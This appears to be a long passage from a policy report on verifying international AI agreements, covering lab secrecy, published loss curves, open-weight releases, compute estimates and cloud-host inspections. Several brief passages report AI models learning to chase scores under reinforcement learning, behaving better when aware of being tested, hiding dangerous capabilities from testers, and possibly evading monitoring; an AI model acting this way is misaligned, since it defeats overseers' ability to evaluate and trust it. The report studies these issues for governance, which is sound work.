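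In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, alleging that the engineer had copied confidential files about its Grok model before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The following month xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to obtain trade secrets. OpenAI answered that it had no interest in other labs' secrets. These are allegations, but the lawsuits show that a leading lab considers leaks through departing staff serious enough to go to court over.

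Rivals can also learn from a model's answers. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek doing this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Both American companies compete with the developers they accused, so their claims deserve some caution. Still, OpenAI has hidden the full chains of thought of its reasoning models since 2024 and cited competitive advantage as one motive, which suggests it took the risk seriously before DeepSeek became famous.

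Response times can reveal something about a closed model's architecture. Using only ordinary access to the models, Epoch AI, a research group, measured how long two GPT models and two Claude models took to start answering as the prompt grew longer. In a standard design, every token attends to every other token, so the computing needed grows with the square of the prompt's length. The Claude models' response times grew almost in proportion to the length, while the GPT models' times curved upward more. Epoch AI inferred that the two companies had made very different architectural choices.

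These leaks weaken the case but don't defeat it, because they expose some secrets more than others. Departing staff take methods and plans with them. Distillation copies some of a model's behaviour, but not its weights or recipe, and it doesn't work on a model that the lab hasn't put on sale. In the previous section, the imaginary Lab A had an exposure of $40 million for its weights and $45 million for its recipe. If staff moves have already made half the recipe known to rivals, *n* for the recipe falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and that exposure falls to $25 million, while the exposure for the weights stays at $40 million.

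The weights of a leading model lose much of their value once a better one comes out, which now happens every few months. A rerun check on a model the lab has already replaced would therefore expose less than one on its newest model. It would also provide less assurance, because the Verifier would learn about a violation only after the lab had benefited from it.

Closed labs therefore have the most to lose if a check puts current weights or unreleased models at risk, and the methods that would protect those are unfinished. The argument is weaker for training methods, which leak anyway, and for checks that never touch the weights. Labs' decisions about what to reveal are also some evidence, and two labs made such a decision publicly in late 2026.

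### The exchange over perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Lower is better for both. The proposals concern the loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and before reinforcement learning.

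On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and argued that they could inform shared safety standards. Labs could adopt common limits and commit not to cross each one until they could better understand and monitor their models. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but considered shared safety measures more urgent. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a wider call for limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want labs to have safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

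Anthropic replied on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and set out three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 collected the figures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). They cover three models that Anthropic has not released. The capability score in the table is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

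| Anthropic model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, its strongest released model | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

A rival can learn from this that Anthropic's private work is well ahead of its products, because a model it had in September scored higher than anything it had released by early December. The November model is the strongest Anthropic uses internally, and it leads Fable 5.2 by 6.9 points, more than the 4.7 points separating Fable 5 from Fable 5.1. OpenAI also revealed an unreleased model, with a loss of 0.732 against 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's because each lab measured loss on different text.

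The figures also show what kind of research has been producing gains, which would help a competitor decide where to invest. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), by staff at METR, which evaluates AI models, analyses OpenAI's data on 13 models. It finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes this as finally some evidence from a closed lab that pretraining still brings gains.

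Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also concluded from the same graph that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 had come almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models, with little improvement in pretraining. Mowshowitz also reported the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve could be a measurement artefact. OpenAI says it had only a small amount of text to test on, so rivals who copy its strategy on the basis of this one graph are taking a risk.

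Perhaps the most useful disclosure was about computing power. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less. Knowing that this is possible is valuable to a rival short of chips, such as a Chinese lab under American export controls. The imaginary treaty in the first section required notification only above 10^26 operations, so it would have missed most of the year's Claude models without any cheating. California's SB 53 has the same threshold, and Anthropic has called since June for lowering it to 10^25.

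The figures contain no weights, no code and no description of data, so a rival learns that something worked without learning what it was. The labs also chose what to publish and when, which they could not do in an inspection. An outside evaluator may already have seen more. Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, who suspects that the unredacted version of a METR report on Anthropic contained similar loss scores, though Calvin says he has no private information. If he is right, Anthropic let an evaluator see the scores weeks or months before it was willing to publish them.

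### Why loss is an awkward thing to verify

Kaplan's most basic objection is that pretraining loss misses whatever a model learns afterwards. OpenAI's models illustrate this. According to 机器之心, GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, 0.876 against 0.902, but a much lower capability score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions that the index scores came from different test configurations, but the 12-point gap is hard to dismiss because the losses would predict the opposite ranking.

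A limit could also push labs towards smaller base models and heavier reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this might be more dangerous, because a badly designed practice task can teach a model to chase its score. Anthropic supported this with results from an automated audit of four models that went through later training together. The larger models showed misaligned behaviour less often, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware of being tested, which may be why it behaved better.

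The most important objection for verification is that labs can easily game loss. A lab could change how it ends pretraining, or train towards a slightly different goal, and get a worse loss without hurting the finished product. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so making it worse would barely affect the lab's business. A lab could look worse on a broad capability test only by selling a weaker product or lying about the result.

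Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability tests, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Both labs have committed to admitting embedded evaluators, who would test the strongest unreleased models. This would give the Verifier a better picture than loss alone, which is a single number, but it would expose more because the evaluators would see what an unreleased model can do and how the lab uses it in research.

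Checking a base model's declared loss could be fairly easy and would expose very little about the lab. A trusted cluster could run each lab's base model on the same secret text and release only the score, adjusted for differences in how models split text into tokens. But if a lab had deliberately trained a base model to have a poor loss, its declaration would still be true, and rerunning the training would reproduce that loss.

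## Open-weight releasers: what publication gives away and what stays hidden

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights ten days later, which ended any exposure from theft of the weights. Developers' technical reports and a yearly index of company disclosures suggest that open-weight developers also give away the architecture, but reveal much less about their training data and methods.

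### What a release makes public

A release contains the weights and a configuration file that specifies how they fit together. Nobody could run the weights without the configuration, so a developer that publishes a model also publishes its architecture. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) uses K3's configuration to describe its design, which has 2.8 trillion weights in 93 layers. K3 is a mixture of experts, a model that contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts per token, so about 104 billion weights are active at a time.

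Rivals can learn more by comparing releases. K3 has the same pattern of layers as an earlier Moonshot model about one fifty-eighth its size. This suggests that Moonshot tried the design on a small model and trusted it enough to use it in its flagship.

Many developers also publish a technical report. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the number and width of the layers and many smaller settings for two models. The larger model has 1.6 trillion weights, 49 billion of them active. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) explains how the company cut the working memory its next model needs for long prompts to about a quarter. A closed lab would probably treat that method as a trade secret.

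Releases usually leave out the training data, the full recipe, intermediate versions of the model and any account of failed runs. They also reveal nothing about models the developer has chosen not to publish. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined included the data recipe requested by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source.

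A few developers do publish everything. Mozilla mentions a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another model as fully open, but that model has 16 billion weights, and K3 has 175 times as many.

The unpublished parts may be worth more to a rival than the published ones. DeepSeek says the later training of V4.1-Flash involved no new algorithms and that all the substantive changes were in the data pipeline, including automated systems that generate practice tasks for the model. A competitor can download and run V4.1-Flash the same day, but it would have to produce its own tasks to train a similar model. The unpublished share in the exposure formula is therefore 0 for DeepSeek's weights and probably close to 1 for its training data.

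### The argument that open models are easy to verify

In June 2026 Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, and Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, argued in The Wire China that open-weight models are an unusually good place for the United States and China to begin cooperating on AI. Their argument has five premises:

1. Anyone can download an open-weight model.
2. Researchers anywhere can inspect and test the downloaded model, and check whether it meets a standard.
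3. They can do this without trusting the developer and without special infrastructure between countries, whereas a closed model would require both.
4. The two governments distrust each other, so they should start with something each can check for itself.
5. Both governments want open models to thrive, and both would suffer if a powerful one caused a disaster.

Loke and Casper propose a joint technical working group, which could lead to shared standards for high-risk open models and later to limits that also cover closed models. Such standards would apply to a large part of the market. Mozilla reports that in August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight.

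Governments already do this kind of checking. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested DeepSeek's models for unsafe behaviour, and a think tank affiliated with the Chinese government has tested fifteen leading Chinese coding models for misuse. The American testers needed no treaty or visit to China, and they could not leak DeepSeek's weights because DeepSeek had already published them. These tests created almost no exposure, less than any of the checks on closed models in the previous section.

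Loke and Casper acknowledge that either side might use safety standards as a weapon. The American agency used US models as its benchmark, and a finding that Chinese models are less safe would help American companies sell theirs. Open weights offer some protection against this, because Chinese researchers can repeat the test on the same file and publish their own results, which they could not do with a closed model.

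### What outsiders can check

Researchers can test these models only where they have enough hardware. At two bytes each, K3's weights take up 5.6 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 70 H100 chips. Few university departments have that many to spare, although the American and Chinese governments certainly do.

Testers who have the weights can remove the model's safeguards, train it further to see how dangerous it could become, and study what happens inside it. They can also take as long as they like. But if they find no dangerous capability, that is still weak evidence that the model lacks one. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous capability.

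A bigger limitation is that the test covers only one file. People modify open models and republish them, and the copies may not meet a standard that the original met. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) cites research showing that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training. An attacker doesn't have to write the examples, because the model can produce them. If the two governments agreed that open models must refuse to help make a biological weapon, testers could check this in an afternoon, but they would learn little about the versions that dangerous people would use. A rule that it must be impossible to modify the model to give such help would be far more valuable, but also far harder to verify.

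Outsiders also can't tell whether the developer has a stronger unpublished model. Moonshot had K3 for at least ten days before the public did, and Alibaba keeps its largest Qwen models closed. A published model shows only the minimum a developer can do, so it can't confirm compliance with a capability limit, which would apply to the developer's strongest model.

Loke and Casper's argument therefore works well for rules about the published file, which is mostly what their proposed standards would cover. It doesn't extend to rules about training, such as the first section's hypothetical limit of 10^26 operations.

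### Working out how much computation a model took

V4.1-Flash shows how far public information can go towards checking such a limit. For a mixture of experts, the rule of thumb from the first section should count only the active weights, because the others do no work on a given token:

training operations ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

V4.1-Flash has 552 billion weights in its main network. It uses 16 billion of them per token when it writes an answer and 8 billion when it reads a prompt. Training makes the model practise predicting tokens, so 16 billion is the better figure. DeepSeek reports 45 trillion training tokens:

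6 × (1.6 × 10^10) × (4.5 × 10^13) ≈ 4.3 × 10^24

That is less than half the European Union's threshold of 10^25. Someone who mistakenly used all 552 billion weights would get 1.5 × 10^26, which is above both the European and Californian thresholds.

Outsiders can check the number of weights by downloading the file and counting them. They can also confirm how many are active, which the architecture determines. But they have to take DeepSeek's word for the 45 trillion training tokens, because the weights don't record how much text was used to produce them.

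The calculation does show how large a lie would have to be. To reach the European threshold, DeepSeek would have had to train the model on about 104 trillion tokens, 2.3 times the number it reported. To reach 10^26 operations, it would have needed about 1,040 trillion, or 23 times as many as it reported. At the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, 16,000 H100s would take about eight days to do the computation implied by DeepSeek's reported figures and about six months to do 10^26 operations. A Verifier who knew how many chips DeepSeek had could at least rule out a 10^26-operation training run over a short period.

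A model's performance is a poor guide to how many tokens it was trained on, because better methods can improve a model as much as more training does. DeepSeek says the base version of V4.1-Flash roughly matches the base version of V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding, with about a third as many weights. An outsider who assumed that equally good models took equal computation to train would badly misjudge the computation used for at least one of them.

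Token counts also depend on how a model divides text. *Motif 3* (2026) reports training on 12.5 trillion tokens, and calculates that the same text would come to more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers it compared. The operations formula requires the model's own count, because those are the tokens the chips processed. If a treaty capped training data in tokens, a developer could fit more text under the cap by using longer tokens.

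A developer can instead report its chips and training time. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model built for a South Korean government project, gives a budget of about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips. Each can do roughly 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training:

512 × 70 × 86,400 × (2.25 × 10^15) ≈ 7.0 × 10^24

At 40% utilisation the total would be about 2.8 × 10^24. These inputs also come from the developer, but an inspector could count the chips and compare electricity records with the declared dates.

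The rule of thumb covers only the main training run. It omits failed runs, small experiments and later reinforcement learning, which California's law counts towards its threshold. To check any of this, the Verifier would need the methods from the previous section. Rerunning part of DeepSeek's training would require intermediate versions of the model and samples of the training data, so it would expose almost everything a similar check on OpenAI would, except the final weights.

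### How much open developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) measures how much companies reveal about their leading models. It consists of 100 yes-or-no questions: 34 about what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 about the model itself, and 36 about its use after release. Seven companies submitted their own reports. The researchers compiled reports for six others from public documents, using an AI agent to search for anything they had missed. Two people scored each answer independently and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then challenge their scores.

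The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall may reflect harder questions, since the team kept only nine from the previous edition unchanged. The table shows the percentage of points that selected developers earned in four areas. The averages include all thirteen companies and are calculated from rounded percentages.

| Developer | Weights of leading model | Data sources | Data size and make-up | Computing power | Risks |
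|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| AI21 Labs | Open | 92 | 0 | 22 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | Open | 17 | 20 | 44 | 20 |
| Meta | Open | 33 | 20 | 22 | 20 |
| Alibaba | Open | 17 | 20 | 11 | 0 |
| Google | Closed | 33 | 0 | 11 | 20 |
| Anthropic | Closed | 25 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| OpenAI | Closed | 8 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| *Average of 5 open developers* | | 52 | 32 | 40 | 40 |
| *Average of 8 closed developers* | | 18 | 5 | 17 | 28 |

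In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), open developers scored higher on average than closed ones in every area, but IBM accounts for much of the gap. IBM scored 95 overall, the highest in the index's history, while DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, compared with about 30 for DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are much better known. Writer, which sells closed models to businesses, earned every point for transparency about computing power. Willingness to disclose seems to depend at least as much on the company and its customers as on whether it publishes weights.

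DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 22% for data sources, the same as Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Inspecting training data would therefore reveal about as much new information about the leading open developers as about the leading closed ones. The open group scored 26% for computing power, compared with 4% for the closed group. All three open developers also disclosed the size of their training data, while none of the closed ones did. Those disclosures make the calculation for V4.1-Flash possible, though nobody can verify the token count.

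On risk disclosure, however, the three open developers scored 13% and the three closed ones 47%. Only four of the thirteen companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, IBM and AI21 Labs, published the results of pre-release risk tests when they released their models. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba may have run tests without publishing the results. Still, the best-known open developers disclosed the least about risk, even though, unlike closed developers, they can't withdraw a model after releasing it.

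The index records what companies publish, but not whether it is true. It also gives each question one point, regardless of how valuable the answer would be to a rival. Companies can stop disclosing at any time. AI21 Labs published its training computation in 2024 but not in 2025, so a Verifier couldn't rely on voluntary disclosure from one year to the next.

### Duties that nobody can carry out after release

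Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that open-weight models come with "no undo button". A closed lab that discovers a dangerous flaw can change its filters, close the accounts of people who exploit the flaw, or shut the model down. A developer that has published the weights can release a corrected version but can't make anyone install it or delete the old one.

That makes several plausible treaty duties impossible to fulfil. An open-weight releaser can't monitor use on other people's machines, so it may not know about an incident it has a duty to report. This matters because incident reporting is on China's published agenda for the US-China dialogue. The releaser can't restrict access either. Loke and Casper note that China bans Hugging Face, the main Western site for downloading models, yet Chinese companies made 41% of the models that people download from it.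 The releaser also can't ensure that the model labels its output as AI-generated, since users can remove the labelling.

A licence can forbid certain uses, but it is difficult to enforce. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that people in China used Meta's models for military purposes despite an explicit ban. Tse and colleagues add that when someone uploads a modified model, the original restrictions often disappear.

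A closed lab struggles to let someone check its compliance without giving away secrets. After release, an open-weight releaser has little left to hide about the model, but it also has no monitoring or power to withdraw the model for an inspector to check. Some laws deal with this by exempting open models from certain duties.

Another option is for download sites and the companies that run the models to take on these duties. Tse and colleagues suggest that they could check who their users are and watch for misuse. This might work fairly well for a model as large as K3, because most people who want to run it would have to rent the machines, but it would work badly for a small model that fits on a laptop. It would also shift the burden to hosts and expose their customers' secrets.

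### Moving the checks before release

A developer that can't fix a mistake after release has good reason to test more thoroughly beforehand. The most detailed proposal of 2026 for such testing is the framework by Tse and colleagues, a collaboration between the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI. Developers would attack their own models before publishing them, by training them further and editing the weights directly, to find the worst that a well-equipped user could do. Auditors would have full access to the weights and internal workings.

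The results would put each model in one of three zones. The developer could publish a green model freely. A yellow model would go to vetted researchers first, or stay available only through the developer's own service while testing continued. The developer would suspend release of a red model. The framework would treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because a closed lab can add safeguards later.

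Z.AI followed a similar process with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Selected security partners tested the model under controlled conditions, then Z.AI offered wider access through its own service. It published the weights only after the safety tests were complete. This shows that a commercial developer will accept some delay. But Z.AI chose the partners and decided when the tests were complete, so the delay isn't evidence that the company would accept a Verifier with the power to stop a release.

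The framework would also be hard to enforce as written. The boundaries between its zones depend on an overall judgement that includes how well society could withstand misuse, so American and Chinese inspectors could disagree in good faith about the same model.

To make such judgements more precise, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that developers describe the attacker they have in mind before testing begins, including the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, money and time. Medical researchers do something similar when they publish their analysis plan before a trial. A developer could then no longer dismiss a worrying result by deciding afterwards that only an unrealistically skilled attacker could have produced it. For open models, the description should probably include a capable team that removes the safeguards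 and shares the modified model, since anyone can then download it.

Even careful tests may not settle whether to release a model. Zhang describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss for tampering before publishing it in August 2025. On a test of practical biology knowledge, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and other open models did about as well. OpenAI released gpt-oss even though the testers concluded that release could add new biological capabilities. If other open models could already provide much the same help, the added risk may have been small, but small risks from several releases can add up to a large one.

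Governments are also focusing more on the period before release. An American executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary testing of high-risk frontier models before deployment. Tests on closed models could give some warning about open ones, which Mozilla estimates are about four months behind.

Pre-release checks should expose relatively little if the developer is about to publish the weights anyway. If a tester had leaked K3's weights on the day of the announcement, Moonshot would have lost a ten-day head start. The training data is more sensitive. Tse and colleagues consider removing dangerous material from it one of the most durable safeguards, because users can't easily restore knowledge that the model never learned. Confirming the removal directly would mean inspecting data that most open developers keep secret. A tester could instead train the finished model on harmful examples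 and see how quickly it becomes dangerous. This would reveal less about the data, but it would show only how well the filtering worked against the methods tried.

An open-weight developer is most exposed when a model fails its tests. It would have to keep the weights private, as a closed lab does, after outside auditors had been given full access to them. The weights would also be especially attractive to thieves, because the audit would have shown that they were dangerous. A developer that expected a model to fail would therefore have good reason to avoid the strictest auditors, or to publish the weights before an audit.

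## Hyperscalers: other people's secrets in the same building

When OpenAI trains a model on machines it rents from Amazon, OpenAI is the tenant and Amazon is the host. Amazon controls the building, the power meters, the network and the software that assigns chips to customers. OpenAI couldn't let an inspector in to count the chips, so the inspection has to involve Amazon, which may know very little about the model. The evidence on how inspections would burden hosts comes from a technical paper that drew on interviews with cloud companies, and from American export rules and bills that concern those companies' customers.

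### What the host of a training run can see

Suppose a lab rents 30,000 H100 chips for 60 days. The host needs both numbers to send a bill, and they are enough to calculate the most training the lab could have done at the chips' peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second:

30,000 × 60 × 86,400 × 10^15 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26

That is above the 10^26 threshold in the first section's hypothetical rule. But at 40% utilisation, the lab would have done about 6.2 × 10^25 operations, and it would have had to average 64% to cross the threshold. The host can't tell from the bill alone whether the lab crossed it, so it would have to measure what the chips did.

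*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) found that hosts already collect a lot of technical information to bill customers, fix faults and run their machines efficiently. The paper drew on six interviews with cloud companies and on the companies' privacy policies.

| Information | Does the host normally have it? | Could a tenant disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, login locations | Yes | Yes, much of it |
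| Number of chips and hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes | Yes, but training would probably become less efficient |
| How busy each chip is | Often | Yes, at a similar cost |
| Weights, training data and code | No | The host has nothing to check |

Traffic patterns help the host tell what kind of work the chips are doing. In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips stay busy and exchange data with each other in regular patterns, but send little to the outside world. A chatbot service constantly exchanges data with its users.

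In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, software used this sort of data to tell ten model designs apart with 95% accuracy. That may not be good enough for a Verifier. Suppose a host runs 1,000 large jobs, 10 of which are training runs that the rule covers, and its software misclassifies 5% of the covered runs and 5% of the other jobs. It would flag nine or ten of the covered runs and about 50 other jobs, so roughly five out of six flags would be false. The experimenters also generated most of the test jobs themselves, and real customers' work is messier.

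A lab could also divide its training among several hosts so that none sees the whole run. Heim and colleagues thought this would be difficult, because each new generation of models needed about ten times as much computation as the last. A lab that wanted 10^27 operations would need at least ten hosts to stay below a threshold of 10^26 at each. That argument holds only while leading models need far more computation than the threshold allows. If a developer could train a leading model with less than 10^26 operations, it wouldn't need to split the run. If the threshold fell to 10^25, the lab in the example could hide its run by using seven hosts. Hosts could catch this by comparing records, but they are competitors, and sharing details of their customers' training runs could break antitrust law.

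The host normally can't see the tenant's weights, data or code. Cloud companies promise not to look at customers' material without permission, unless they must to keep the machines working or to comply with the law. Confidential computing would back that promise with a technical barrier. It might also let a tenant prove one fact about its work, such as which safety test it ran, without showing the host anything else. Until chips are secure enough for that, a host can reliably report how much computation a tenant used but can say little about what the tenant made with it.

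### Three sets of secrets

An inspector who enters a hyperscaler's data centre comes near secrets that belong to different companies.

| Secrets | Examples | Who loses if they leak |
|---|---|---|
| The host's engineering | Building layout, custom chips, utilisation, energy contracts | The hyperscaler |
| The tenants' work | Weights, code, customer data, the size and timing of training runs | Each tenant and its customers |
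| The host's own models | Gemini, in Google's case | The hyperscaler, as a closed lab |

There is little direct evidence on how much the engineering secrets are worth. Some are already partly public. Google has published papers on the design of its AI chips, and both Google and Alibaba have released data on how jobs run on their clusters. Other details remain private. When Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy 20 years of power from a restarted reactor at Three Mile Island, it announced the deal but not the price. A competitor that knew the price, and how many of Microsoft's chips sat idle, could work out how far Microsoft could cut its own prices. A data centre's layout is more of a security problem. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may become more interested in data centres as a way to harm rivals, and knowing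 where the cooling and power lines run would be useful to an attacker.

The tenants' secrets are harder to protect fairly, because inspecting one tenant can expose the others. Suppose four labs share a site and the Verifier wants to check only one. If a visit has a 5% chance of revealing how fast each lab is expanding, and that would cost each lab $200 million, the expected loss across all four is $40 million. The three labs that the Verifier isn't checking bear $30 million of it.

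Managed access could reduce this exposure considerably. Large AI jobs usually run on machines set aside for a single customer, so the host could lead inspectors to one hall by an agreed route and cover the labels elsewhere. Racks of chips look much the same from outside, and a visitor is far more likely to learn how many chips a tenant has than how it trains its models. The Verifier would then have to take the host's word about which tenant uses which machines, unless it could trace the network cables.

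The host's own models raise the same issues as a closed lab's, except that the host produces both the declaration and the meter readings that should confirm it. This happens, for example, if Google trains Gemini in its own buildings.

### Why a host can't consent for its tenants

A hyperscaler can agree to show an inspector its own cooling system but not a tenant's work, partly because its contract with the tenant promises confidentiality. If Amazon voluntarily opened a tenant's files to a Verifier, it would break that promise, and the tenant could sue or leave.

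Because of the exception for legal compulsion, a host that can't volunteer information can still provide it when a law requires it to. An international agreement would therefore need domestic legislation that orders hosts to cooperate. This might not be very difficult for basic usage records. Heim and colleagues point out that privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR protect individuals and put fewer limits on data about companies. The number of chips a lab rented is mostly company data, but a law that exposed the medical questions people typed into the lab's chatbot would meet much more resistance because those are personal data.

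Hosting some customers' data brings extra legal duties. Hosts of health records must meet special security standards, and American arms-control rules require hosts to keep arms-related data away from foreign persons, which would include any Chinese inspector. ProPublica found that Microsoft had used engineers in China to maintain Pentagon systems for nearly a decade. Microsoft had American "digital escorts" supervise them to get around a requirement that people who handle sensitive data be US citizens or permanent residents. Dudley and Burke (2025), in *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*, report that Congress then barred staff in China and other adversarial countries from servicing these systems.

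An escorted Chinese inspector would be in much the same position as those engineers, though with less access to the software. Congress seems very unlikely to allow this in a building that serves the Pentagon, whatever a treaty said. Hosts could keep defence workloads in separate buildings, but they would then have to convince the Verifier that no commercial training was happening in those buildings.

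### Cloud providers as reporters and checkers

If inspectors can't easily enter, the host could do some of the checking for them. Banks already do this when they verify customers' identities and report suspicious payments, a practice called know-your-customer. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed applying it to large buyers of computing power. *Governing Through the Cloud* developed their proposal into the idea that cloud companies could act as intermediaries between AI developers and the government. Most later discussion builds on that idea.

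The paper would have hosts secure their tenants' models against theft, record who used how much computing power, verify what tenants declare, and cut off tenants that break the rules. Verification would start with a list of the machines powerful enough to train a leading model. Anyone wanting to rent one would have to prove their identity and declare their planned use. The host would compare the declaration with its measurements, ask for an explanation if they didn't match, and refer serious cases to the regulator.

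This limits exposure because information leaves the host only when something looks wrong. The regulator doesn't receive continuous reports on every lab's experiments, and no new outsider enters the building. It also affects few companies, since very few customers rent computing power on that scale.

The scheme has an obvious weakness for an international agreement. A US regulator may trust Microsoft's report on a tenant, but the Chinese government has no reason to, and the same is true of the US government and Alibaba's reports. Heim and colleagues accept that hosts would need supervision too, and suggest spot checks, licences and a register of chip sales. A foreign Verifier would want to take part in the spot checks, so inspectors would again need access to the building, although perhaps less often and with narrower questions.

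The paper also raises concerns about hosts with a stake in the outcome. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so each host gains if the developer it hosts gets ahead of rivals. Where the host and the developer are the same company, the paper says the regulator may need to inspect directly.

### Where the American measures stand

The US government has adopted parts of this idea and dropped others.

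| Measure | What it means for hosts | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Know-your-customer rule | Verify foreign customers and report foreign training of large models | Proposed in January 2024, apparently never finalised |
| Remote Access Security Act | Might need licences to rent controlled chips to some foreign customers | Passed the House in January 2026 |
| Cloud Security Act | Could voluntarily report suspected misuse | Introduced in June 2026 |
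| Remote-access rule | Must have a licence for chips abroad that serve large Chinese customers | In force since 19 November 2026 |

The proposed know-your-customer rule came closest to the paper's proposal. The Department of Commerce (2024) based it on two presidential orders, one from 2021 on verifying foreign customers and one from 2023 on AI. According to the National Law Review, the rule would also have let the department restrict access for certain foreign people or countries. President Trump repealed the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the basis for reporting on large models. Two months later, the AI law database AGORA still listed the rule as unfinished in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*.

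Congress has tried to give the department clearer powers. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let the department regulate remote access to controlled chips in the same way as exports. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, noted that the bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee. A similar bill died in the Senate in 2024. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Banking Committee's chairman agreed on 3 December to attach three other chip bills to the annual defence bill. The Remote Access Security Act doesn't seem to be among the three bills that lawmakers had proposed adding in July, which are covered in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

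The Cloud Security Act is more modest. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) quotes one of its sponsors as saying the act would give companies the "legal clarity" to report bad actors. This suggests that hosts worry that reporting a customer without an order would break the law or their contracts.

Meanwhile the Commerce Department acted without a new law. Since 2009 it had held that renting out computing power is not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the November rule narrows this position without abandoning it. The rule controls the chips instead of the rental. A company needs a licence to ship advanced chips abroad if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based, or with a parent, in China or another country under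 a US arms embargo.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. An H100 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At the speed per chip Meta achieved when training Llama 3.1, that many chips would need more than ten years to do 10^26 operations, so the rule covers customers far too small to train a leading model from scratch.

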